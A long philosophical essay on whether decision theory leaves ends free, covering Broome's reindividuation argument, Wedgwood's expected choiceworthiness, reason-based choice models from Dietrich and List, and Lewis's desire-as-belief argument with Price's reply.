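They might explain that they would hate to win nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. In that case, winning nothing in L1 is a worse outcome for them than winning nothing in L3, where they had no certain prize to turn down. If we treat these as two outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears.

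Completeness also excludes people who can't compare some outcomes. The encyclopedia entry raises doubts about whether everyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality applies only to the judgements a person has and doesn't require her to have one about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility lists incommensurable goods, unbounded value, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to the theory. A moderate Humean who accepts all four axioms therefore has to explain why holding one end absolutely sacred would be incoherent and not just unusual.

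### Broome's argument

Many people who appear to break an axiom turn out to satisfy it when outcomes are described in finer detail. Broome argues that the axioms become empty if there is no limit on how finely outcomes can be described, and that a Humean can't accept any such limit.

His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024) sets out Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and he would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him.

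His reasons are sensible, so it would be harsh to call him irrational. He can say that "home" is two outcomes, staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. The cycle then disappears, because he ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

The same move looks quite ordinary in an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Mamou (2018) also discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple. But when his host offers him two apples, one big and one small, and will eat the other herself, he politely takes the small one. His choice makes sense because taking the big apple and leaving her the small one is, for him, a different outcome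 from taking the big apple and leaving her the orange.

But anyone can do this. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can distinguish A when the alternative is B from A when the alternative is C, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, so that her preferences no longer form a cycle. The traveller can do the same with her train ticket. If we accept every such division, no pattern of preferences violates transitivity.

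We can't use the money pump to decide which divisions to accept. Suppose Maurice pays £1 to go mountaineering instead of staying at home, £1 to go to Rome instead, and £1 to stay at home after all. He ends up at home, £3 poorer. He will say that this is not the outcome he started with, because keeping his first option would have meant staying at home like a coward, and he now stays at home having turned down only Rome. We can't say he lost his money for nothing unless we already know that the two outcomes are the same, which is what we wanted to find out.

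Broome suggests two ways to limit the divisions. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless there is such a difference. Both have much the same effect. On either rule, Maurice may rank the two ways of staying at home differently if one of them really is cowardly, but someone whose only reason is that the alternatives were different must rank them equally.

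In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome argues that a moderate Humean can't accept either rule, because both would forbid some preferences however well they fitted with a person's other preferences. A Humean who rejects both rules must admit that rationality allows any pattern of preferences among the things people can actually choose between. Broome concludes, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

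Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, seemed to show that a coherent preference could still be irrational, but a Humean could refuse to call him irrational without saying anything about Maurice or the traveller. If Broome is right, she can't keep the cases separate. To call anyone irrational for having circular preferences, she needs the same kind of rule as one that the day of the week can't justify a preference between two equally bad pains.

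Broome's rules are hard to apply, however. He thinks a difference counts if it affects how good an outcome is, as cowardice does. Filipović supposes instead that Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because at home he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes that evening worse in the relevant sense, or whether Maurice should ignore the feeling. To decide, we need a theory of what is good. This is a real difficulty for Broome, but it doesn't help Humeans, because unlike him they can't accept that rationality depends on such a theory.

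### Can a Humean reply?

James Dreier thinks Maurice has to do more than rename his outcomes. Maurice ranks "home instead of Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the alternative to staying home. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would rather be at home than on a mountain if there were nothing cowardly about staying home. His preferences are transitive if he says yes and still form a cycle if he says no. Dreier adds that Maurice would be irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or didn't care how staying home compares with the particular alternative.

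Mamou objects that Dreier's test can count people as irrational because they have different reasons for the same choices. Mauricette chooses as Maurice does, but she does so because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer any kind of staying at home to the mountains, so she fails the test, although she seems as rational as Maurice. We can easily fix this by splitting Rome, instead of home, into two outcomes, one with homesickness and one without, and asking Mauricette about Rome without it. Mamou replies that a person might then have to examine a great many imaginary preferences before she could call herself rational. But most of us could answer such questions if asked.

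Filipović raises a more serious objection with the example of Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault, so he can easily have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier asks for. Filipović concludes that any circular pattern of choices, however silly, would pass the test.

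A Humean can criticise Herb without telling him what to want. In Filipović's example, Herb's only objective is a higher return on his investment, and the other shares on offer don't affect what Fiat will earn. By his own standard, then, buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen is as good as buying Fiat instead of Renault, yet he ranks them differently. If Herb minds owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, and minds it for its own sake, then he has another end besides the return. That end is odd, but a Humean who accepts preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can hardly call it irrational.

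On this reply, transitivity still forbids a person to rank options in a circle if she doesn't care about the differences that would break the circle. But it no longer rules out any pattern of choices, because an observer can't exclude the possibility that she does care. Broome says a Humean must accept this consequence. An economist who thinks preferences only summarise choices can't accept it, because on that view there are no facts about what Herb cares about beyond what he picks. Someone who thinks preferences are attitudes that explain choices seems able to accept it, just as we accept that a man's behaviour alone doesn't prove that his beliefs contradict one another without inferring that logic is empty.

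The remaining position is weaker than most decision theorists would like. Filipović points out that if a person's own interests determine both which outcomes to distinguish and how to rank them, almost anyone who can give a reason counts as rational. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects that, without some restriction, every possible action confirms the claim that everybody maximises utility.

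Mamou tries to avoid the problem by limiting what a moderate Humean has to defend. Decision theorists, Mamou argues, assume that the description of a problem already includes everything that matters to the agent. A textbook example about bets on coloured balls, for instance, assumes that the gambler cares about the money and not about the beauty of the colours. Maurice is irrational if he says that the description with three outcomes is complete, but not if he says that the one with four is, and he can't say both. We need a separate theory to choose between the descriptions, because moderate Humeanism, as Mamou understands it, only covers what to require once we have one.

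This answers the objection that the axioms are empty, but it gives little support to the view that ends are free. The separate theory may have to specify which differences a person can reasonably care about, and Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans could succeed there.

Some disputes about descriptions can be settled without a judgement about ends. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. Mamou notes that we can call them inconsistent only if we assume that the two versions describe the same outcomes. A Humean can reasonably assume this if people care only about who lives and who dies, because the same people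 live and die in both versions. But Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in more than wording, because in one he has refused to climb a mountain.

Another option is to require transitivity only in some cases, as Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*. Filipović similarly suggests that different norms may hold in different areas of life. We could then leave "home" as one outcome, accept that Maurice's preferences are circular and rational, and still demand transitivity of an investor like Herb. But we would need a criterion for which areas call for transitivity. If a Humean bases it on the nature of each area, whatever the agent's own aims, they have again accepted a standard that doesn't come from the agent.

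### Summary or quantity?

People often say that decision theory takes a person's utilities as given. What this means depends on what utilities are. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two views of this, drawing on Lara Buchak and José Luis Bermúdez. On the view Buchak calls formalism, the only real facts about a person's preferences are how she ranks her options, and a utility function just restates that ranking in numbers. On the view Buchak calls psychological realism, the strength of a preference is a real fact about the person's mind, and her ranking is evidence of it.

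Formalists derive an agent's utilities from his preferences. Hume's man prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch, and we give the destruction a utility of 0.4 because of how he ranks it against gambles between a scratch and no harm, so the number doesn't explain his preference. He maximises expected utility just by having preferences that obey the axioms, and nothing else in his mind has to correspond to the numbers. Blume and Easley point out that if rationality is consistency of choice, knowing only that someone has chosen consistently so far doesn't let us infer anything about what she will choose from a new set of options. Formalists can still advise her if she has ranked enough lotteries to fix her utilities, because only one ranking of a new lottery will then be consistent with her earlier rankings. But if she doesn't like that ranking, she can restore coherence just as well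 by revising the earlier ones.

For a realist, a person can have coherent preferences that fail to serve her ends. Suppose Ana wants to reach her interview on time as strongly as a utility of 0.95 for the train would indicate, but because of her thrifty upbringing she ranks every lottery as though that utility were 0.5. Her preferences obey the axioms, and she takes the bus. A formalist would say that her utility for the train is 0.5, so the bus is the right choice for her, while a realist can say that she is neglecting something she wants very much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises the general puzzle. The theory seems to require both that people's attitudes be consistent and that they prefer the means to their ends, but people may be able to meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

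Realists also need the theorem less. Such proofs assume that a person has complete preferences over an infinite range of prospects, which nobody has. Wedgwood points out that a realist can drop this assumption, because the strength of someone's preferences might be measurable even if she has never ranked most of the prospects. A formalist needs the ranking, since without it there is no utility function. Wedgwood also argues that preferences as Humeans understand them need not even satisfy transitivity and independence.

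"Given" therefore means different things on the two views. On the formalist view, we construct utilities from a person's preferences, so it makes no sense to ask whether the utilities justify those preferences. On the realist view, utilities describe something in her mind before we calculate anything, which is closer to Hume's picture of passions that reason has to serve. But something already in her mind can still be open to criticism, as a false belief is.

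The theorem applies to any ranking that obeys the axioms, so it doesn't show what kind of mental state a utility measures. Broome's *The Coherence of Good* (1991) argues that the relation "better than" obeys them too. Perhaps for this reason, people use "utility" both for how good something is and for a number that represents preferences. Broome (2023), in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, summarises an article in which he calls this ambiguity very damaging and recommends keeping only the second use. A realist might think that the 0.4 for Hume's man measures how strongly he feels drawn to one prospect and repelled by another, and Hume would say that such a feeling can't be mistaken. But it might instead measure how good the man thinks the destruction of the world would be compared with a scratched finger, and he could be wrong about that.

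## What would decision theory be if it maximised goodness instead of preference?

The expected utility rule doesn't specify what its numbers measure. If they measure preferences, Hume's man can follow the rule perfectly while he destroys the world to save his finger. If they measured how good the outcomes are, he would need some reason to think that destroying the world was the lesser evil.

Wedgwood defends a neo-Aristotelian theory, on which a rational choice maximises the expectation of a certain kind of objective goodness. On the theory he calls neo-Humean, it maximises expected utility instead, where utility measures how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another.

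Wedgwood tries to show that the neo-Humean theory fails by its own standards, whereas critics often ask what authority our preferences have over us, since we can sometimes resist them. The theory needs preferences that a utility function can measure, so a rational person's preferences must obey axioms such as transitivity and independence. Wedgwood looks for a mental state that "preference" could refer to and that would obey these axioms. In ordinary English, to prefer one thing to another is either to like it more or to choose it. A person can do one without the other, as when a man likes coffee better with cream but drinks it black on his doctor's orders. Some decision theorists also use the word for a judgement that one thing is better than another.

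Wedgwood sets aside mere tendencies to have such states, because they don't have to be as coherent as the states themselves. A woman might tend to be 70 per cent confident of rain when she is gloomy and 40 per cent confident of a dry day when she is cheerful. These add up to more than 100 per cent, but she isn't clearly irrational if she never has both levels of confidence at once. He also sets aside preferences that economists attribute to people only because they behave as if they had them. Such preferences may help predict behaviour, but he wants to know when a person's actual thinking is rational.

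### Likings

A rational person's likings often conflict. In one of Wedgwood's examples, someone is drawn to reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it would be illuminating, but also dreads it because it is hundreds of pages of earnest argument. He isn't irrational, but his likings don't put reading the book and not reading it in any consistent order. Each liking responds to only part of what matters, whereas decision theory needs preferences that take account of everything the person considers relevant.

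A Humean might answer that likings combine into one overall desire. Wedgwood replies that an all-things-considered desire would have to come from reasoning, while likings arise more like sensations, so the overall desire would be a kind of choice or judgement. Wedgwood's reply seems too quick, because Hume thought that passions could mix, cancel out or overpower one another without reasoning. But Hume also thought that the strength of a passion varied with how vividly people pictured things, so a Humean who relies on Hume's psychology has little reason to expect the resulting desires to obey the axioms.

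### The army or the church

Choices look more promising because a person who chooses has to settle on something, though her choice doesn't show a preference if she picks arbitrarily between options she regards as equally good. Wedgwood therefore divides choosing into two steps. The person first decides which options are eligible, and if there are several, she picks any one of them. On this definition, she prefers one option to another if, supposing she counts at least one of them as eligible, she counts only the first.

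Suppose Martin is choosing between a career in the army (A) and a career in the church (B), an example Wedgwood takes from Broome. He has thought about both and finds neither better, but he doesn't find them exactly equal either. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, yet he still doesn't find the army better than the church when he imagines it with $500 more in salary (A+). He is sure only that A+ is better than A.

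| Careers on offer | Careers Martin counts as eligible |
|---|---|
| A and B | A and B |
| A+, A and B | A+ and B |

If only A and B are on offer, both are eligible, so Martin has no preference between them. When A+ is also on offer, B is eligible and A is not, so by the definition he now prefers B to A. No fixed utilities fit both situations. If A and B both have a utility of 10, then A+ must have more, perhaps 11, and Martin would have to reject B in the second situation. If we raise B to 11 to prevent this, he would have to reject A in the first.

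A neo-Humean could represent Martin's preferences with several utility functions at once, and say that he prefers one option to another only if every function gives it a higher number. Two functions are enough here:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Second function | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Martin may choose any option unless he prefers some available alternative to it. The two functions rank A and B differently, so he may choose either. When A+ becomes available, it scores higher than A on both functions, so he may no longer choose A. He may still choose A+ or B, because neither scores higher than the other on both. The numbers stay fixed, and the rule permits exactly the choices that seemed right.

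Wedgwood knows of this approach but thinks the case defeats it, because every function would have to rank B above A in the second situation and not in the first. This follows only if preferring B to A is just counting B as eligible and A as ineligible. It seems more natural to say that Martin rules out A because he prefers A+ to it, and that he still has no preference between A and B. So the case shows that a single utility function can't represent him, and that preferences aren't choices of the kind Wedgwood describes. A Humean who thinks that preferences explain choices can accept both points if she stops requiring rational people to have complete preferences.

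She could instead follow Maurice, who counted staying at home as a different outcome when the alternative was different. "The army when only the church is available" could then have a different utility from "the army when a better-paid army career is available". Wedgwood answers that formalists can't say this, because they derive utilities from a theorem that allows the same outcome to appear in every possible lottery, and an outcome tied to one set of alternatives can't. Realists, who think the strength of a preference is a fact about the mind, don't need the theorem. But if preferences are choices, realists have to explain what it would mean to choose the army over the church more strongly than tea over coffee.

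### Expecting goodness

Before turning to judgements of value, Wedgwood considers a deliberately silly definition, on which preferring one option to another means expecting more money from it. Such preferences would be transitive, because they follow the order of the expected sums. But it would be absurd always to choose by them. Suppose a ticket pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected payment is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 without end. Someone who always chose by these preferences would therefore have to buy the ticket at any finite price.

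Decision theorists avoid this result by letting each extra dollar add less utility than the one before. The silly definition leaves no room for such a measure, because the expected sums of money already determine the ranking. Wedgwood thinks something similar happens when we define preferences as judgements of value, except that people really should choose what they expect to be best.

Preferring an option can't simply be believing that it is better. Suppose Ruth is 55 per cent confident that one job is better than another by 1 unit of goodness, and 45 per cent confident that it is worse by 100 units. She thinks the first job is probably better, but she would be foolish to take it, because the expected difference in goodness is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 100 = −44.45. She also has to consider how much better or worse it might be.

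In Wedgwood's example, an agent thinks an option is equally likely to be good to degree 0 or to degree 10, so its expected goodness is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose the option is to spend a year translating a minor poet. Ruth knows exactly what the year would be like, how the translation would turn out and who would read it, but she may still wonder whether it would be worth doing. If she assigns the same probabilities as Wedgwood's agent, and another way to spend the year is certainly good to degree 4, she should translate the poet.

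On the neo-Humean theory, a person's uncertainty affects the calculation only through the probabilities of outcomes, and Ruth already knows what will happen. She might be unsure how much she wants to translate the poet, but she can't be wrong to want it as much as she does. On the neo-Aristotelian theory, she can be unsure or mistaken about the numbers assigned to the outcomes, because they measure how good the outcomes are.

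Ranking options by expected goodness is transitive for the same reason that ranking them by expected money is, as long as the agent's degrees of belief are coherent. But the theory no longer needs preference or utility. Ruth's beliefs about how good each option is already determine what she should choose, and Wedgwood concludes that calling the result a preference adds nothing. He thinks that only preferences of this kind have to obey the axioms, so relying on them turns the neo-Humean theory into its rival.

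This argument gives more support to a theory about goodness than to one about *objective* goodness. Sharon Street, who ties people's reasons to what they value, could agree that Ruth should follow her beliefs about what is good, and add that the truth of those beliefs depends on Ruth's own values, without changing the calculation. Wedgwood needs a further argument, about what makes such beliefs true, to show that some ends are bad whatever a person values.

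If goodness is objective, the theory can criticise Hume's man for preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Suppose the scratch is bad to degree 1, and he is 99 per cent confident that the destruction of the world would be neither good nor bad, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it would be bad to degree one billion. The expected badness of the destruction is then ten million, so he should accept the scratch, even if he would much rather not. To escape this conclusion, he would have to be almost certain that the world's destruction doesn't matter, and a neo-Aristotelian can say that nobody could rationally be so sure. Because this criticism depends on his beliefs about value, a defender of the theory has to explain what counts as evidence for such beliefs.

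The same arithmetic can also lead to strange conclusions. If a woman assigns a probability of one in a million to the idea that picking a flower is bad to degree one billion, the expected badness of picking one is 1,000. She would have to put up with hundreds of scratches rather than pick it. A neo-Aristotelian could reply that even one in a million is too high for such an idea, but then what she should do depends heavily on very small degrees of belief that nobody can measure with confidence.

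### Another kind of preference?

Wedgwood's argument works by elimination, so it fails if some suitable mental state is not a liking, a choice or a judgement of value. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman proposes one. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012), he argues that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", since these could satisfy the axioms and combine with beliefs to determine choices. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, and total because they include everything the agent thinks relevant. If Jill's moral commitments affected her choice but not her preferences, her preferences and beliefs would not be enough to explain her choice.

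Wedgwood objects that Hausman never explains how such evaluations differ from judgements that one thing is better than another. The decision theorist James Joyce thinks preferences are judgements of this kind, and he could give them the same role in explaining choice that Hausman gives evaluations. Hausman adds that preferences motivate people, but many philosophers think some value judgements do too. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner also takes Hausman's evaluations to be judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. He rejects Hausman's account and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference.

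A Humean can defend Hausman's proposal further. Hausman allows a total ranking to rest partly on a whim. The man who wanted there to be parsley on the moon could rank a moon with parsley above one without it, all things considered, and not believe it was any better. Hume's third example is a man who prefers what he acknowledges to be his lesser good. If people can have such preferences, a total evaluation isn't a belief about goodness, and Wedgwood is wrong to treat the two as the same thing.

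But the more the Humean separates preferences from beliefs about goodness, the harder it is for her to say why preferences should be transitive. If Ruth believes that one job is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, at least one of her beliefs is false. If she merely ranks them that way on a whim, she has no false belief. Hausman can make transitivity part of the role preferences play in economics, but this doesn't show that someone with circular rankings has made a mistake. The Humean can appeal to the money pump, but that argument depends on the agent caring about the money. Wedgwood's theory seems to explain better why circular preferences are a mistake, provided that goodness comes in amounts we can compare and add.

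### What choiceworthiness measures

The quantity that a rational person maximises can't be goodness in any ordinary sense. Suppose we could measure some kind of good in units, and a woman has to choose between 100 units for certain and an equal chance of 0 or 201. The gamble has an expectation of 100.5, but it seems rational for her to take the certain 100. Wedgwood infers that the theory needs a special kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness. A rational choice then maximises expected choiceworthiness.

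Wedgwood doesn't say how to measure choiceworthiness. He identifies it by its role in the theory, works out one thing that must be true of it, and leaves a fuller account of it and of the relevant kind of expectation for later. Without an independent measure, the theory may be empty. If 0, 100 and 201 units have a choiceworthiness of 0, 1 and 1.9, the gamble has an expectation of 0.95 and the woman should play safe. If 201 units have a choiceworthiness of 2.1 instead, the expectation is 1.05 and she should gamble. We could choose the number to fit whatever she does, just as a formalist derives utilities from a person's rankings. To criticise her choice, Wedgwood would have to know how choiceworthy 201 units are before he knows what it is rational to do.

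Wedgwood covers part of the measurement in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2013), where he compares options only with one another under each possible state of the world. According to *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, he measures an act's value in each state by how far it is above or below the average for the available acts. Ana, for example, had to choose between a train and a bus. If the road is clear, the bus is worth 1 and the train 0.95, so the bus scores +0.025 and the train −0.025. If it is jammed, the bus is worth 0 and the train 0.95, so the bus scores −0.475 and the train +0.475. With an 80 per cent chance of a clear road, the bus's expected score is −0.075 and the train's is +0.075.

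Ana still takes the train, by the same margin of 0.15. The two methods can rank acts differently only when choosing an act gives the person evidence about which state she is in. The new method makes the value of an act depend on which other acts are available, which fits what Wedgwood says about choiceworthiness. But we need to know how much each outcome is worth before we can take an average, so the new method leaves open where the original numbers come from.

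Incommensurable goods, such as Martin's two careers, are also a problem for choiceworthiness. Wedgwood accepts that it sometimes gives only a partial ranking. When A and B are the only careers on offer, they aren't exactly equal, but neither is more choiceworthy than the other, so Martin may rationally choose either. When A+ is also on offer, A+ and B are both more choiceworthy than A. So whether B is more choiceworthy than A depends on what else is on offer.

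A neo-Humean may complain that Wedgwood objected to utilities that would have to change with the situation, but now lets choiceworthiness change with it. Wedgwood can fairly reply to formalists that their utilities, unlike choiceworthiness, come from a theorem that requires fixed outcomes. But realists don't derive their utilities from the theorem either, so they could give the same reply.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Wedgwood assumes Martin knows how each career will turn out, so Martin can compare them without calculating an expectation. Suppose instead that Martin can join a training scheme that will send him to the army or the church with equal probability. To calculate the scheme's expected choiceworthiness, we need a number for each career on a common scale, and there is no such scale if the careers are incommensurable. A neo-Aristotelian could use several scales and say that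 one option is better than another only if it is better on every scale. This may work, but the neo-Humean can do the same with a set of utility functions. The case of the two careers therefore gives little reason to prefer one theory to the other.

### Building preferences from reasons

Another way to improve on standard decision theory is to ask where preferences come from, without assuming that they aim at what is good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If we know only that someone prefers one film to another, and not whether she prefers it for its humour or its beauty, we have little idea what she would think of a third.

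Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a mathematical account of how reasons might produce preferences. They treat a reason as a statement that is true of some options and false of others, such as "health care is available to everyone". It is a motivating reason for a person if it can affect which options she prefers. In their example, she considers two such reasons, that health care is available to everyone and that it is cheap for her. Suppose she gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and adds up the weights of the reasons that are true of each option and currently motivate her:

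| Health care | Both reasons motivate her | Only availability does | Only cheapness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| For everyone, cheap for her | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| For everyone, expensive for her | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not for everyone, cheap for her | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not for everyone, expensive for her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the price motivates her, she prefers the cheap system that leaves people out to the expensive one that covers everybody. If she also comes to care whether everyone has health care, she reverses this preference. She has learned nothing new about the two systems, and the weights haven't changed. Standard decision theory treats her preferences between fully described outcomes as fixed, so it can't explain the change. Dietrich and List suggest that deliberation can produce changes like this, for example when a vivid description of someone's experience of war makes a listener take war into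 consideration.

In general, the weights need not be numbers. Dietrich and List prove that a single way of ranking combinations of reasons can account for all of a person's preferences, whatever motivates her at the time, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. She is indifferent between two options if exactly the same motivating reasons are true of both.
2. If she acquires new motivating reasons, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those options stays the same.

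The second condition seems to fail for a man who prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant but switches when he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux wine, even though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that he must have acquired another reason at the same time, such as that the food is sophisticated, which is true of one of the restaurants.

Even when a person's preferences are always transitive, the reasons behind them may go in a circle. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer who can choose a car that is fast and big, fast and green, or big and green. When speed and size motivate him, he ranks speed alone above size alone. When size and greenness do, he ranks size above greenness, and when greenness and speed do, he ranks greenness above speed. His preferences among the three cars are transitive each time, because no car on the market has only one of these qualities.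 If such cars existed, he would have to put speed, size and greenness in one order when all three motivated him, and the circle would disappear. Testing only whether his preferences are transitive at any one time could therefore miss a serious confusion about what matters to him.

This approach also offers another description of Martin's choice. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List allow a person to care about how an option relates to its context, as well as about the option itself. When A+ is on offer, A is also a worse-paid version of another available career. If Martin counts this against A, he can rule A out without changing his view of the army or the church. A Humean could accept this description, since it relies only on what Martin cares about.

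It is less clear what makes a property one of a person's reasons. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model based only on cup colour will predict the choice correctly, even though the person is choosing by taste. Dietrich and List could say that only the person's actual reasons belong in the model, but then they can't use the model to explain what makes something a reason.

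Schwarz adds that the model leaves out many ordinary reasons. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but a woman who carries one may not care about the rain itself. She cares about staying warm and dry, and the rain matters because it makes the umbrella useful. Dietrich and List's reasons describe her ends, while the rain belongs to her reasoning about means.

A person's reasons don't have to be good ones in their theory, either. Dietrich and List describe a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because this would make oil cheap. This motivating reason explains his preference, but hardly any theory of just war would accept it as a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which bear on what a person *ought* to prefer. We can put normative reasons into the same formulas to work out what someone ought to prefer, but only if we already know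 which reasons are normative and how to weigh them.

This allows people to go wrong in two ways. The policy maker may have the wrong reason. Hume's man may have the right reasons, if he counts both the destruction of the world and the scratch as bad, but he gives far too much weight to the scratch. To say that the weight is wrong, we need a standard that the formulas don't contain. Dietrich and List deliberately leave open what the weights represent. Without changing the numbers in the health care table, a neo-Aristotelian can take the weights to express judgements about how good different combinations of reasons are, and a Humean can take them to describe only what a person is disposed to prefer.

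## Can wanting something be the same as believing it good?

If the weights a person gives to her reasons are judgements about what is good, she may not need desires as a separate state of mind. How much a rational person wants something might just be how confident she is that it is good. An argument that changed her mind about what is good would then change what she wants, and reason would govern her desires as directly as it governs her beliefs. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to prove that desire cannot be the same as belief in this way.

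In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that doing so would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume says that a belief has moved you to act against your desire. Lewis answers that you also wanted to hire the best candidate, and that this desire was merely "cold", much like one of Hume's calm passions.

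The opponent can reply that the cold desire is the same thing as the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that no rational person could have the belief without the desire. Lewis attacks this reply using only the mathematics of how rational people change their minds, without relying on Hume's claim that passions represent nothing.

### The derivation

Lewis gave a simpler version of the argument in a 1996 sequel, *Desire as belief II*. Let C(A) be a person's credence in A, which is how confident she is that A is true, and let V(A) be how much she values A's being true. Lewis writes Å, or "A-halo", for the claim that A is good. For simplicity he treats everything as either good or not good, and measures value on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument runs as follows:

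1. A rational person values A exactly as much as she believes that A is good, so V(A) = C(Å).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much she values A.
3. The first claim still holds after she learns A. Her credence that A is good is now what it used to be on the supposition that A is true, which we write as C(Å | A).
4. Since the value hasn't changed, this credence can't have changed either, so C(Å | A) = C(Å).

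The second claim holds because, in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis uses, the value of A is an average of the values of the different ways A might come true, weighted by how probable each is given that A is true. This average already assumes that A is true, so learning that A is true doesn't change it. The claim may still sound odd, because people stop wishing for things once they have them.

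Lewis's conclusion is that A and "A is good" must be independent, meaning that supposing one true never makes the other more or less likely. But often they aren't. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller gives the example of John, who goes to a party only if he is in a good mood, and whose good mood makes the party a success. His arrival is therefore evidence that it is good he came. If the two were always independent, nothing could ever be evidence of its own goodness.

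Restricting the first claim to cases where A and Å are independent doesn't help, because one piece of news can make them dependent. Suppose Vera is giving a party. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that John will come and a 50 per cent chance that it would be good if he did, and she regards the two questions as unconnected. A friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one is yes. Vera rules out both being no and keeps the other possibilities in the same proportions.

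| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| John comes, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| John comes, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| John stays away, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| John stays away, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that it would be good for John to come is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But if we suppose that he comes, only the first two equally likely rows are left, so her credence on that supposition is still 1/2. The first claim therefore implies that she should value his coming at 2/3 now and at 1/2 when he walks in, while the second implies that his walking in can't change the value.

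Ordinary news raises the same problem as the friend's peculiar message. Lewis's 1988 argument implies that no single discovery can change both how likely a person thinks something is and how much she desires it. In an example that Piller quotes, Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the anger of pirates by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic then learns that Stanley is not an orphan. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, since they will soon find out too, and he is more confident that their anger would be good, since Stanley deserves it. Frederic does not seem irrational. Lewis concludes that we must give up either the first claim or the standard rule for revising credences, which Vera followed, and he keeps the rule.

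### Price's conditional version

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the first claim uses the wrong credence. Vera should value John's coming to the degree that she believes it would be good *supposing that he comes*, so V(A) = C(Å | A). Her friend's message left that credence at 1/2, and it will still be 1/2 when John arrives.

In Price's example, a man cares only about money and is his aunt Agatha's sole heir. By his standards, her death this year would be good if and only if there is no recession, because a recession would wipe out her fortune. She would hate to die while the market is down, so she will try to stay alive through a recession. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a recession is 50 per cent likely, and that she has a 20 per cent chance of dying this year if it happens and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her nephew's credence that her death would be good is 1/2. But her death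 would be evidence that there is no recession, so his credence on the supposition that she dies is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 3/4. Decision theory also gives her death a value of 3/4, which matches Price's version and not the original.

Piller objects that Price's version fails for people who believe this is the best of all possible worlds. They think whatever happens will turn out to be good, so they must give the highest value both to an event and to its not happening, which Piller finds inconsistent. But someone who believes everything is for the best has nothing to hope for or fear, so it seems right that she prefers neither.

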